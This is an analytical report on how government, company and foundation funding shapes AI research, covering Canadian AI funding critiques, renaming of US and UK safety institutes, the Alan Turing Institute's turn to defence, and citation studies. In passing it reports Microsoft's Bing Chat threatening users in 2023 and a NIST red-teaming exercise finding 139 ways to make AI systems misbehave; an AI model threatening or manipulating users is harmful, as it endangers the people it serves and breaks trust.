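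Her main finding was that 72% of the money went to for-profit organisations and only 13% to universities. Organisations in Québec received 43% of the total. Four recipients received almost two-thirds of all the money: Scale AI; the flight simulator maker CAE; AbCellera, which was developing antibody treatments for COVID-19; and a technology consortium in British Columbia. Most of the C$1.1 billion therefore went to industrial policy and had little to do with what professors chose to study.

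The 72% also depends heavily on how she counted. Scale AI's C$230 million is more than her total for all non-profits, so she must have classed it as for-profit, although Colleret and Gingras describe it as a non-profit. CIFAR's C$125 million from the 2017 budget would have made it her fifth-largest recipient, but it isn't on her list of the largest, so her keyword search probably missed it.

| How the money is counted | For-profit | Non-profit | Universities |
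|---|---|---|---|
| As Brandusescu published it | 72% | 16% | 13% |
| With Scale AI as a non-profit | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| With CIFAR's C$125m added as well | 46% | 43% | 11% |

The corrected figures still support Brandusescu's view that companies benefit most, since Scale AI spends its money on projects with businesses. They give less support to her claim about research. She argues that universities act as intermediaries because their research and graduates serve the private sector even when a professor receives the grant, and she bases this mainly on her interviews. Jason Edward Lewis, who studies digital media at Concordia University, asked her why public agencies still fund AI research that does not critically examine cultural bias. His question is about an agenda effect. The federal database could help answer it because it includes descriptions of the awards, so a researcher could sort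 the university grants by subject and by whether a company took part.

### Montréal compared with Toronto

The fullest account of how ties might change research is *Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires*, a master's thesis by Senneville-Robert (2021) at Québec's Institut national de la recherche scientifique. He argues that universities supply a research institute with scientists, while companies supply data, computing power and high salaries. The two sides bargain over the institute's rules, such as who owns inventions and whether a professor may also work for a company. In his account, these rules create incentives that influence both which problems researchers choose and the quality of their work.

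One possible result is that a company's laboratory rewards accuracy and neglects whether people can understand a model's decisions or how much energy the model uses. Senneville-Robert describes this as a risk and does not document a case. He has better evidence for the earlier steps in his argument. In 2017 Mila became a separate non-profit with a mandate to pass technology on to businesses, and it later housed a Samsung laboratory and a start-up incubator.

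His comparison of the two cities partly favours Montréal. Toronto's economy was almost twice as large, and the city had about 210 AI start-ups to Montréal's 120. He assumed that the two cities had similar numbers of AI researchers, and reasoned that those in Toronto therefore had more offers from companies. In his view, this drew Toronto's academics away from scientific norms such as collaboration, while weaker demand in Montréal left room for Bengio to spread his commitment to ethical AI. A professor at Mila told him there were "rough times" after businesses jumped in, but that researchers had kept the city's collaborative spirit.

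Two cities are too few to separate the effect of company demand from everything else that differs between them, and Senneville-Robert himself gives weight to the personalities of Bengio and Toronto's Geoffrey Hinton. He held 12 interviews with 11 people, only two of whom were AI researchers, both in Montréal. He says he stopped while new interviews were still adding information. He also collected 686 newspaper articles, but warns that such coverage largely follows companies' announcements. He did not analyse any scientific papers, so the last step of his argument, that incentives affect research, remains a hypothesis.

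### How to measure an effect on research

A researcher could start with the 20 chair-holders listed by Colleret and Gingras and compare papers by the nine who had a company position with papers by the 11 who did not. The comparison could look at the papers' topics, the measures of success they use, and whether they examine harm from commercial AI. It should cover the years before and after each appointment, because companies may hire people whose work already suits them.

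Twenty people would be too few for a reliable comparison. If three of the nine and seven of the 11 had published on harm from commercial AI, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The 143 chairs that CIFAR now supports would give a more reliable answer, especially if their students were included.

Government influence is harder to test this way, since all 20 had federal money. A fairer comparison group would be professors whom an institute nominated for a chair but CIFAR's committee narrowly rejected. If the winners moved towards the government's priorities and the rejected nominees did not, the money would be the likely reason.

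Testing for a sponsorship effect would require a different set of papers. Reviewers could gather studies that test a company's AI system and check whether researchers with ties to that company report better results, as the drug reviewers did. The useful evidence about the 2018 committee would be its minutes and the proposals it rejected.

### Do the replies answer the critics?

In response to Brandusescu, Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi for *Federal funding for Canada’s big AI push flows to small group* (2021) that Montréal, Toronto and Edmonton already had a long history in the field and a critical mass of experts. She added that some chair-holders work elsewhere and that CIFAR has a programme on AI and society. Her reply is a good explanation of why the money went to three cities, but it does not address the ties between chair-holders and companies.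 ISED did not directly answer when Hemmadi asked whether its funding for AI companies came with ethical requirements.

In 2025, Mila's scientific director made a broader defence, arguing that public money pays for work that companies neglect. Some of Mila's projects, such as its satellite maps of farmland, fit this argument well. Government grants also let a professor refuse a company's offer. But the critics' complaint also covers work that neither companies nor governments want, which the director's argument doesn't address. Company work is also hard to tell from public work when the same person does both, as nine of the 20 chair-holders did.

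Defenders can also point to the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles that the Université de Montréal began drafting with public consultation in 2017. It shows that leading figures in the network were willing to discuss the harms of AI years before most governments did. Brandusescu objects that a small group of well-known people designed the process behind closed doors, and that the principles are open to interpretation and have no legal force. But she also cites the citizens' proposals and the detailed report that the organisers published, which qualifies her objection about closed doors.

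Senneville-Robert goes further, arguing that the organisers selected the issues and that citizens lacked the expertise to challenge them, so the consultation could only give democratic approval to principles the organisers already held. He believes this approval then helped justify closer links between universities and industry. His evidence about the design of the consultation is relevant, but it does not prove that the organisers intended this outcome. Comparing early drafts with the final text would show whether citizens changed anything important. Even if they did, the declaration would be weak evidence of independent research, because people can sign good principles and still avoid studying a partner's product.

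Bengio's career is the most striking counterexample. He held a federal chair, and while taking public money, most recently for LawZero, he has become one of the best-known critics of the companies building the most advanced AI. Public funding clearly hasn't silenced him on that subject. But he is a poor test of the structural argument, which is about ordinary researchers who need the next grant. He has a permanent post, a Turing Award and donors in several countries. The companies he criticises are also mostly American, and his government funders want alternatives to them. A stronger example would be a junior professor at Mila who publicly opposed Ottawa's plans for rapid AI adoption and then had a grant renewed.

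Bengio's earlier views fit the critics' argument better. In 2019 he was on the board of Element AI, a Montréal company he had co-founded that had received about C$132 million in public investment that year. He said then that there was no way to succeed without being willing to "push on the gas as much as is reasonable". The American company ServiceNow bought Element AI in late 2020, and his public warnings about advanced AI came later. One would expect this sequence if business ties had influenced him, but also if he had changed his mind as AI systems became far more capable. One career is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

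### What has changed since 2021

Brandusescu has since turned from how the money is distributed to the conditions attached to it. *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI* (Brandusescu, 2025) focuses on Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. ISED announced a C$240 million investment in Cohere in December 2024. The same month, Cohere made its models available through software from Palantir, an American data company whose systems US immigration authorities use. She objects that Ottawa sets no limits on the partnerships that publicly funded companies may form. She also warns that foreign buyers could take over Cohere, as they did Element AI and the smart-glasses maker North.

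Her proposals include stricter conditions on public investment, independent oversight of companies' ethics codes and open discussion of failed investments. They target companies, and she does not test whether funding changes academic research. Stricter conditions could reduce independence if applied to universities.

The federal government has kept its commercial priorities. A briefing ISED prepared after the 2025 budget still recommends closer collaboration between researchers and industry, though it also acknowledges that universities need predictable long-term funding. The national strategy of June 2026 is much larger than anything the critics studied. The extra C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute is about 2% of the total in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*.

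Many of the same people are still influential, though some have changed roles. Mila's scientific director, Hugo Larochelle, was one of the nine chair-holders with a company position. Patrick Pichette, a partner at the investment firm Inovia Capital, was among the ten best-connected people on the 2019 map. The Logic reported in November 2026 that members of Parliament had questioned him about his ties to Cohere. Inovia, now Mila's partner in the Venture Scientist Fund, had three people on Québec's advisory committee. An updated map would also have to include LawZero, which is tied to Mila through Bengio and Valérie Pisano.

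## When governments changed the agenda

The Montréal critics inferred influence from who sat on whose board. In 2025 the American and British governments openly showed what they wanted by rewriting an agreement, renaming two institutes and sending a letter to the chair of a third. Canada's government changed its language but didn't tell any research body to change direction. Public requests show what a government wanted and what power it had to insist. It is harder to show that the research changed as a result, because some of these bodies were already changing for other reasons.

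### New wording at the US standards agency

NIST, the US standards agency, runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that help it work out how to measure AI. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the founding notice, described its purpose as "safe and trustworthy" AI. Members sign a cooperative research agreement, a contract to share work with a federal laboratory.

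In March 2025 NIST sent its partners a new version of their research agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a Wired report, NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also deleted work on authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling synthetic content. Four months earlier, the US government had helped launch an international research agenda on those subjects in San Francisco.

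NIST had little financial power over the consortium's members, who receive no grants from it. A professor who studied fairness with other funding could sign the new agreement and carry on, or leave the consortium. A member who left would lose a say in how the United States measures AI. The rewording therefore affected the government's own standards work more directly than it affected university research.

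Outsiders can't easily tell whether the consortium's work changed because, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST has not published records of its meetings, goals or results. In May 2026 the agency also dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and told existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes. Yet one of the six new task groups deals with the bias and limitations of generative tools, and another with risks and impacts. NIST also restarted the consortium's earlier group on chemical and biological security.

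Bias therefore remains on the agenda, but the 2025 wording doesn't specify what kind. The group could continue the old fairness work, for example by testing whether a hiring tool marks women down, or it could test only whether chatbots lean to the left, which would be new work under the same heading. Its first publications should show which it has chosen.

### The renaming of the US AI Safety Institute

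In February 2025 Fortune (2025) reported fears that layoffs at NIST would gut the US AI Safety Institute. The institute survived, and on 3 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He could do this without anyone's consent because the institute was part of his department and had no permanent basis in law.

Lutnick justified the change by claiming that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) also sets out the centre's new tasks:

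- It serves as the AI industry's main point of contact in government.
- It makes voluntary testing agreements with developers.
- It leads unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- It examines foreign rivals' AI systems for hidden flaws and malign influence.
- It defends American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

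The institute tested for dangerous capabilities under its old name and continued to do so after it was renamed. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) disagreed, arguing that the government had shifted its focus from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition.

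The word "demonstrable" supports Carvao's reading. Testers can already demonstrate that a model helps a novice write malware, but they cannot demonstrate in advance that people will lose control of a more capable system, and the task list does not mention that danger. The centre's duty to defend American technology abroad also gives it a reason to be quiet about the flaws of American models. But the government still funded research on loss of control, a central safety problem, after it stopped using the word "safety". A year later, the centre became a sponsor of AI Forge, which pays universities to study how people can keep control of more capable systems.

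### Ending grants early

Unlike renaming an office, which leaves university research alone, ending a grant stops a study already under way. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would end awards that no longer matched its priorities. It named diversity programmes and misinformation among the subjects it would stop funding, and that spring it ended more than a thousand grants. The terms of US federal awards commonly allow agencies to end them for this reason.

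The subjects NSF named did not include alignment. Researchers who studied deepfakes, or whether chatbots change political opinions, were more exposed. Some funders count this work as AI safety, including CIFAR, which has funded such projects as part of Canada's safety programme. An American team with a similar project would have had good reason to worry or to change how it described the work.

Researchers and universities went to court, with mixed results. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered several agencies, including NSF, to restore grants to University of California researchers. In August the Supreme Court ruled 5–4, in a case about medical research grants, that claims for the money probably belong in a separate court that handles federal contract disputes. That court can award compensation but generally cannot order an agency to restart a project, so a doctoral student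 whose study stopped in 2025 would gain little if the university were paid in 2028.

By 2026 the dispute had spread from existing grants to new ones. A proposed rule would let political appointees choose among research proposals. If it takes effect, officials will have less need to end grants on subjects they dislike, because they will be able to reject the proposals. Outsiders would find these rejections much harder to detect than cancelled grants, since agencies seldom publish rejected proposals.

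### The UK AI Security Institute drops bias

Britain was the first to rename its institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). Days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, the American vice-president had called for less regulation, and Britain and the United States had declined to sign the summit's declaration.

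The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The department added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a change, at least on paper, because ministers had originally asked it to study social harms too, as eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* notes. AISI is part of Kyle's department, so he, like Lutnick, could change its agenda himself.

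Kyle maintained little had changed. He told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that his department dealt with bias and free speech elsewhere. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the risks he meant were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the AI Security Institute would no longer focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He thought it unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms the agency would now ignore. The AI Now Institute, an American group often critical of the AI industry, objected to the agency's partnership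 with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

Birtwistle and Kyle could both be right if the institute had done little work on bias. In that case the new remit would have changed almost nothing for its own staff. University researchers had more to lose, because within weeks of the renaming the institute's grants moved from work on schools, courts and the media to work on the security of AI systems. Counting the institute's papers and grants by subject, before and after February 2025, would show how much work stopped.

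Alignment research benefited from the new agenda. In his statement, republished by the British politics website Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. Less than six months later, the institute opened the Alignment Project, its largest grant programme. The trade body techUK reported in *Budget Bytes* that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, which techUK had asked for in its budget submission. The institute thus narrowed its agenda while its funding grew, and it kept work that the technology industry wants the state to pay for.

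### The letter to the Alan Turing Institute

In July 2025 Kyle tried to redirect the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, although it is a charity governed by trustees and he did not run it. The institute has worked mainly on health, the environment and national security, and more recently on responsible AI and ethics. BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* describes Kyle's letter to its chair, Doug Gurr, in which he asked the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first and to consider new leaders. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes Kyle as writing that the institute's non-defence work "would need to be reoriented".

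Kyle had power over the institute because it relied on government money. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, had awarded it £100 million in core funding over five years, or £20 million a year. That is equivalent to about 44% of the £45 million income it reported for the year to March 2024. Kyle wrote that the institute should keep the funding it needed to carry out reforms, but that further investment would depend on delivering his vision. He added that the government might review the institute's long-term funding the following year. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reports that he also wanted the reforms to reduce its dependence on government money from 2026–27. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) reports that defence research had more security,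 since its funding would continue for three years.

The institute publicly welcomed the letter and promised to work with the government on its priorities. But it had been in trouble for more than a year, so the letter's effect is difficult to isolate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A review by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body, finds a clear need to change the institute's governance and leadership |
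| End of 2024 | 93 staff sign a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership |
| April 2025 | The chief scientist says the institute will take forward 22 of its 104 projects |
| July 2025 | Kyle sends his letter; the two directors of a programme that helps the public sector use AI resign |
| August 2025 | Staff complain anonymously to the Charity Commission |
| September 2025 | Jean Innes, the chief executive, steps down |
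| Autumn 2025 | The institute reports that it has closed, spun out or completed 78 projects, and starts a mission to defend critical infrastructure from cyber-attacks |
| April 2026 | UKRI's next review recommends a single mission with defence at its core |
| November 2026 | A further review finds "positive progress" on value for money |

The dates suggest that Kyle's letter did not cause the closures, although Computer Weekly attributes the loss of 78 projects to it and UnHerd (2025) describes it as an instruction to close most of the institute's research programmes. In April, the institute already planned to keep only 22 of its 104 projects. That meant closing 82, slightly more than it reported closing in the autumn. Ministers may have pressed for cuts in private before April. In May, however, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was independent and was handling the changes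 internally, according to Westminster Brief's *Science and Innovation*.

The letter had more effect on what came after the closures. Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* reported that the institute agreed in August to do more defence work. Its board asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, how it could best support the government's ambitions. At the end of October a peer asked what the government was doing to stop the new cyber-defence programme from taking money from other research. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied on 12 November that health and the environment were still two of the institute's three "grand challenges". Her reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), described Kyle as "proposing" changes but gave no assurance about the money.

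Five months later the proposal was nearly a condition of funding. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged the institute's value for money and fit with national strategy "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted a single mission built on national resilience, security and defence, and UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan. In October the institute advertised for a senior scientist to work on "sovereign language modelling", at a salary of up to £115,000. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) describes its recent past as a "torrid period" that led many people to question its role.

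The staff complaint is weaker evidence of political interference than it first appears, because its main target was the institute's own management. BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* lists accusations that the leaders misused public funds, presided over a culture of fear and failed in the charity's mission. The staff also blamed Kyle's letter for "a crisis in governance" and feared that losing the grant would destroy the institute. Gurr told the BBC there was "no substance" to the accusations. UnHerd dismissed the complainants as people whose projects had been cut, which may explain why they complained, but their accusations could still be true.

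Kyle also had a reasonable case for stepping in. Staff and an official review had criticised the leadership before he wrote his letter, and UnHerd cites complaints from researchers that the institute had done little for British AI. But Kyle did not explain in the letter why better management required a turn to defence. Those who praised the new focus included Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, which supplies software to the armed forces.

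UKRI's reviewers also recommended that the institute reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny, which implies that it no longer had enough of either. Outside scrutiny could protect the institute's independence because scientists could object in public if it dropped good work for poor reasons, although they could not overrule a minister.

### Canada's turn towards adoption

When ministers launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, they spoke of disinformation, election interference and other dangers. In his first speech as AI minister, in June 2025, Evan Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". A year later the national strategy, AI for All, treated safety largely as a way to earn the trust needed for wider adoption.

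Safety funding rose over the same period. If the full C$300 million offered to LawZero arrives and Canada pays half of it, Canada's commitments will total C$250 million, including the C$100 million for its safety institute. That would be five times the sum it announced in 2024. Solomon's speech alone would have suggested a cut, so a government's language is a poor guide to its safety budget.

Unlike Kyle, Solomon did not ask an existing research body to drop a subject. CIFAR's agreement to fund safety research runs until 2029, and its awards after his speech, on subjects such as alignment, fake evidence in the courts and inequality between languages, do not suggest a turn to adoption. It is too early to tell whether the new money will bring one. Ministers chose LawZero themselves, and officials can direct the safety institute's extra testing work more easily than they can direct professors,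 so any change in Canada's agenda will probably come through what the government adds.

### Setting priorities and interfering with findings

Governments defend these changes by arguing that taxpayers provide the money and elected ministers answer for how public bodies spend it. Kyle's department said he wanted "real value for money for taxpayers" and a Turing Institute positioned "where the British public expects it to be". Governments also chose the earlier priorities. In 2023 a Conservative government told the British institute to study social harms, and the Biden administration put "safety" into the name of the American one. If it was legitimate to set those aims, it is legitimate for later governments to change them. Britain's long-standing Haldane principle limits this power by leaving the choice of individual projects to researchers, but the government still sets broad priorities.

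This defence covers the choice of questions, but not the other two parts of research independence, which are reaching findings and publishing them. If a ministry stops paying for studies of bias in hiring software, voters and researchers can see this agenda effect and argue about it, and a foundation could pay for the studies instead. But if the ministry pays for a study and then asks the team to soften its conclusion, or holds the report back until after an election, it misleads the public about what the researchers found. No electoral mandate justifies that, because voters need accurate findings to judge whether the minister's priorities were sensible.

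By this test, Kyle was setting priorities when he renamed the British institute. He announced the change, explained it to Parliament and left the staff free to report what their tests found. His letter to the Turing Institute was also about priorities, but he went further by suggesting new leaders for the charity. An institute's leaders decide what it publishes as well as what it studies, and leaders who owe their posts to a minister may hesitate to publish a study that embarrasses the ministry.

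NIST's request to reduce "ideological bias" is harder to classify. Researchers can fairly ask whether a chatbot leans to one side, but a request to reduce the bias assumes that it exists. Supporters of the change could reply that the deleted phrase "AI fairness" also rested on an assumption, that AI systems treat some groups unfairly. Either phrase does little harm so long as members can report that they looked for a bias and found none.

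Ending a grant midway comes closer to interference, because it stops research before it can produce its findings. NSF ended misinformation grants on the grounds that the research might help others restrict Americans' free speech. It was objecting to how people might use the results of studies that its own reviewers had approved. An agency that only wanted different research could have let the existing grants finish and changed its next call for proposals.

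Officials can also withhold findings without instruction from a minister. In October 2024 NIST helped run an exercise in which outside researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had not published the results. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that the report was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. If they are right, NIST withheld a finished safety study before the new president took office.

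## Company and foundation money in AI research

Companies and foundations seldom make their requests publicly, unlike ministers, who use open letters and speeches. Researchers studying these funders' influence on AI research have therefore relied on professors' CVs, the acknowledgements in papers and the grants that donors announce.

### Professors with company money

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the web pages and CVs of 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked for ties to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Element AI, the Montréal company that Bengio co-founded. The percentages below exclude professors whose published records had too little information to classify them.

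| Professors | Had a company grant or award | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Abdalla and Abdalla lacked the records to classify 118 of the 267 professors for company grants. If none of those 118 had company money, the 52% would fall to 29%, and if all of them did, it would rise to 73%. The last column is less reliable, because a single internship is enough to record a yes, while recording a no requires a complete career history.

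Abdalla and Abdalla found that professors who write about AI ethics were no more likely to have company grants than other AI professors, so their study gives no sign that companies singled out potential critics. They worry that people who spend years around a company's money come to share its view of what an ethical problem is, even if nobody intends it. They do not claim that the companies meant to influence academics, because they cannot prove it. Historians know what tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits forced the release of their internal documents.

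The study also ignores the amount and date of funding, so a small award from ten years ago counts as much as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a 2022 blog post, states that 84% of computer science professors receive industry funding. That number probably comes from Abdalla and Abdalla. If so, the post misstates the result, which counts any past tie and covers only four elite universities.

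Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and the post's own research covers sponsorship of 25 leading ones from 2019 to 2021. Six of the ten organisations that sponsored the most of these conferences were Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind. NSF typically gave $15,000 to $25,000 per event, while top sponsors often gave more than $50,000. In return, companies received publicity, private meeting rooms and lists of job seekers.

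Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who has helped organise such conferences, replied under the post that it contained no evidence of control. He said the conferences he knew paid their core costs from registration fees and used company money for extras such as student travel, so they could manage without it. He also suggested that academics might instead be setting companies' research agendas, because companies had hired so many professors. But he agreed that academic research must counterbalance industry on questions of who gains and loses power from AI, and that governments and foundations should fund it steadily.

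### What company-funded papers cite

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences up to 2022. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of all the papers. The most frequent public funders included the European Union's research programme and Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council.

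| Funder acknowledged | Papers | Median citations received | Average age of the work cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 4.8 years |
| Public body or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 4.9 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | Just over 5 years |

The typical company-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the typical publicly funded one. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers reached a high citation impact, compared with 4% of those funded by public bodies and non-profits, but this comparison is misleading because a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count and a publicly funded one needed 893. These thresholds are the h-indexes of the two groups, meaning that 570 company-funded papers had at least 570 citations each and 893 publicly funded papers had at least 893. The percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The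 h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation also favors the smaller, company-funded group.

The median is a fairer measure, but a real gap in citations could still have several causes. Companies publish widely used software, such as Meta's PyTorch, and researchers cite the paper that introduced it. They also hire people who are already well known. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

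Gnewuch and Ruas's claim that company-funded research is insular needs care. For each type of funder, they measured how much more often its papers cite one another than papers in general cite them. The difference was about two percentage points for company-funded papers and larger for the other two groups, so publicly funded papers favour their own group more than company-funded papers do. They suggest that public agencies create networks of researchers through targeted programmes and shared review panels. Public money could be shaping what researchers study, but researchers with similar interests could also be applying to the same agencies.

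Company-funded papers cite work that is, on average, only about seven weeks newer than the work cited in publicly funded papers. With nearly 50,000 papers, even a gap this small is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is hard to see what harm it could do.

The study does not include NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because it was missing from the database. A single person classified the main funders. The study could also count company researchers' work as unfunded if their papers do not thank their employer. The data end in 2022, before most governments had a programme for AI safety.

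### Ties that papers leave out

Counts based on acknowledgements miss any money that authors do not mention. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than 1,000 recipients of Meta's awards or fellowships on the company's research blog, but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. A thousand researchers would normally write far more than 472 papers, but these numbers do not give a rate of concealment because researchers' output varies. Some authors disclosed company money but declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think most of them saw the money as irrelevant.

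Undisclosed ties matter more when researchers advise on policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined a 2024 article in which 17 authors argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching AI rules. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not mention. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies such as Databricks. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies.

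Readers could reasonably have wanted to know about the five authors' ties to companies that future regulation might affect. The omission does not show that the five wrote what their companies wanted. Casper and colleagues identified no such tie for the other 12 authors, who made the same argument. Casper and colleagues were also arguing against the article, because they want governments to act earlier.

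They argue more broadly that the available evidence depends on what someone chose to study and publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report on the cause. If governments wait for proof before they regulate, companies that control the data can influence when that proof arrives. This is a good reason for governments to pay for safety research themselves.

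None of these studies compares what company-funded researchers and others found about the same system. They can show who funded the research, which papers other researchers cite and sometimes which ties the authors did not disclose, but not whether a funder distorted a finding.

Showing that a company has influenced a study usually takes inside information, as Meta's joint study of the 2020 US election illustrates. The team published its plans in advance to assure readers that it would not hide results. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The study's published papers did not mention the measures at first, so the reviewers could not allow for them. A count of funding or citations would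 not have distinguished the study from any other collaboration with a company.

### The biggest foundation

Foundations can also shape research, though their grantees often see less reason to worry about it. In 2026 a group of philosophers published an open letter asking journals to make authors disclose ties to the AI industry. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about the letter, supports disclosure but argues that foundations steer research at least as much. Its example is the Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities and decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants. The essay, whose author disclosed a foundation grant of his own, also raises the possibility that AI companies fund work on existential risk because it makes their technology look important.

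Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a similar position in AI safety, supplying about 70% of the foundation money that Manifund counted for 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building more than doubled in 2025, from $168 million in 2024. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

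Few governments could change course as quickly as the foundation has. As late as March, its chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. It has since reduced the number of steps needed to approve a grant, and a typical one now needs the agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The foundation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. The money will fund a new institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

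A foundation's speed helps researchers in a field that changes every few months. But it also means fewer people see a proposal before the foundation accepts it, so the views of individual grantmakers carry more weight. Britain's Alignment Project took about five months from first outlines to announced awards, and separate groups judged the proposals at each stage.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive warned against a funder thinking it has all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. Yet the foundation now also proposes new organisations and encourages existing grantees to submit bigger plans, forms of influence that would never appear in a call for proposals.

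### From a state laboratory to a foundation grant

In July 2026 the foundation Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant to date, awarding $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research. Resolution's founder, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. The grant equals about two years of the institute's planned budget and is more than four times what the Alignment Project gave to 60 projects.

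Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution aims either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard, so a discouraging result would still fulfil its purpose. That protects its findings better than a promise to deliver a working method would. However, Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder, which makes it even more dependent on one source than LawZero will be on two governments.

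The grant also changes the competition for staff. Resolution says it pays well above what universities and non-profits normally pay, although it cannot match the shares that AI companies offer. A state laboratory on a fixed budget may struggle to keep its researchers when both foundations and companies can outbid it. But Resolution will also pass on a small part of its grant to alignment researchers elsewhere, some of whom might be academics who had hoped for a second round of the Alignment Project.

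A foundation can also affect a government's research agenda without giving the government any money. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advises the British institute's Alignment Project, which also refers applicants to Redwood's list of problems. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. The institute had good reasons to consult Redwood, a leading group in the field. But a researcher turned down by Coefficient Giving might find that the government program had consulted some of the same people.

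### The letter about NIST and RAND

A foundation's influence on a public programme became a political dispute in the United States in 2023, when the standards agency NIST was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to the agency on 14 December asking how it would fund and oversee the work.

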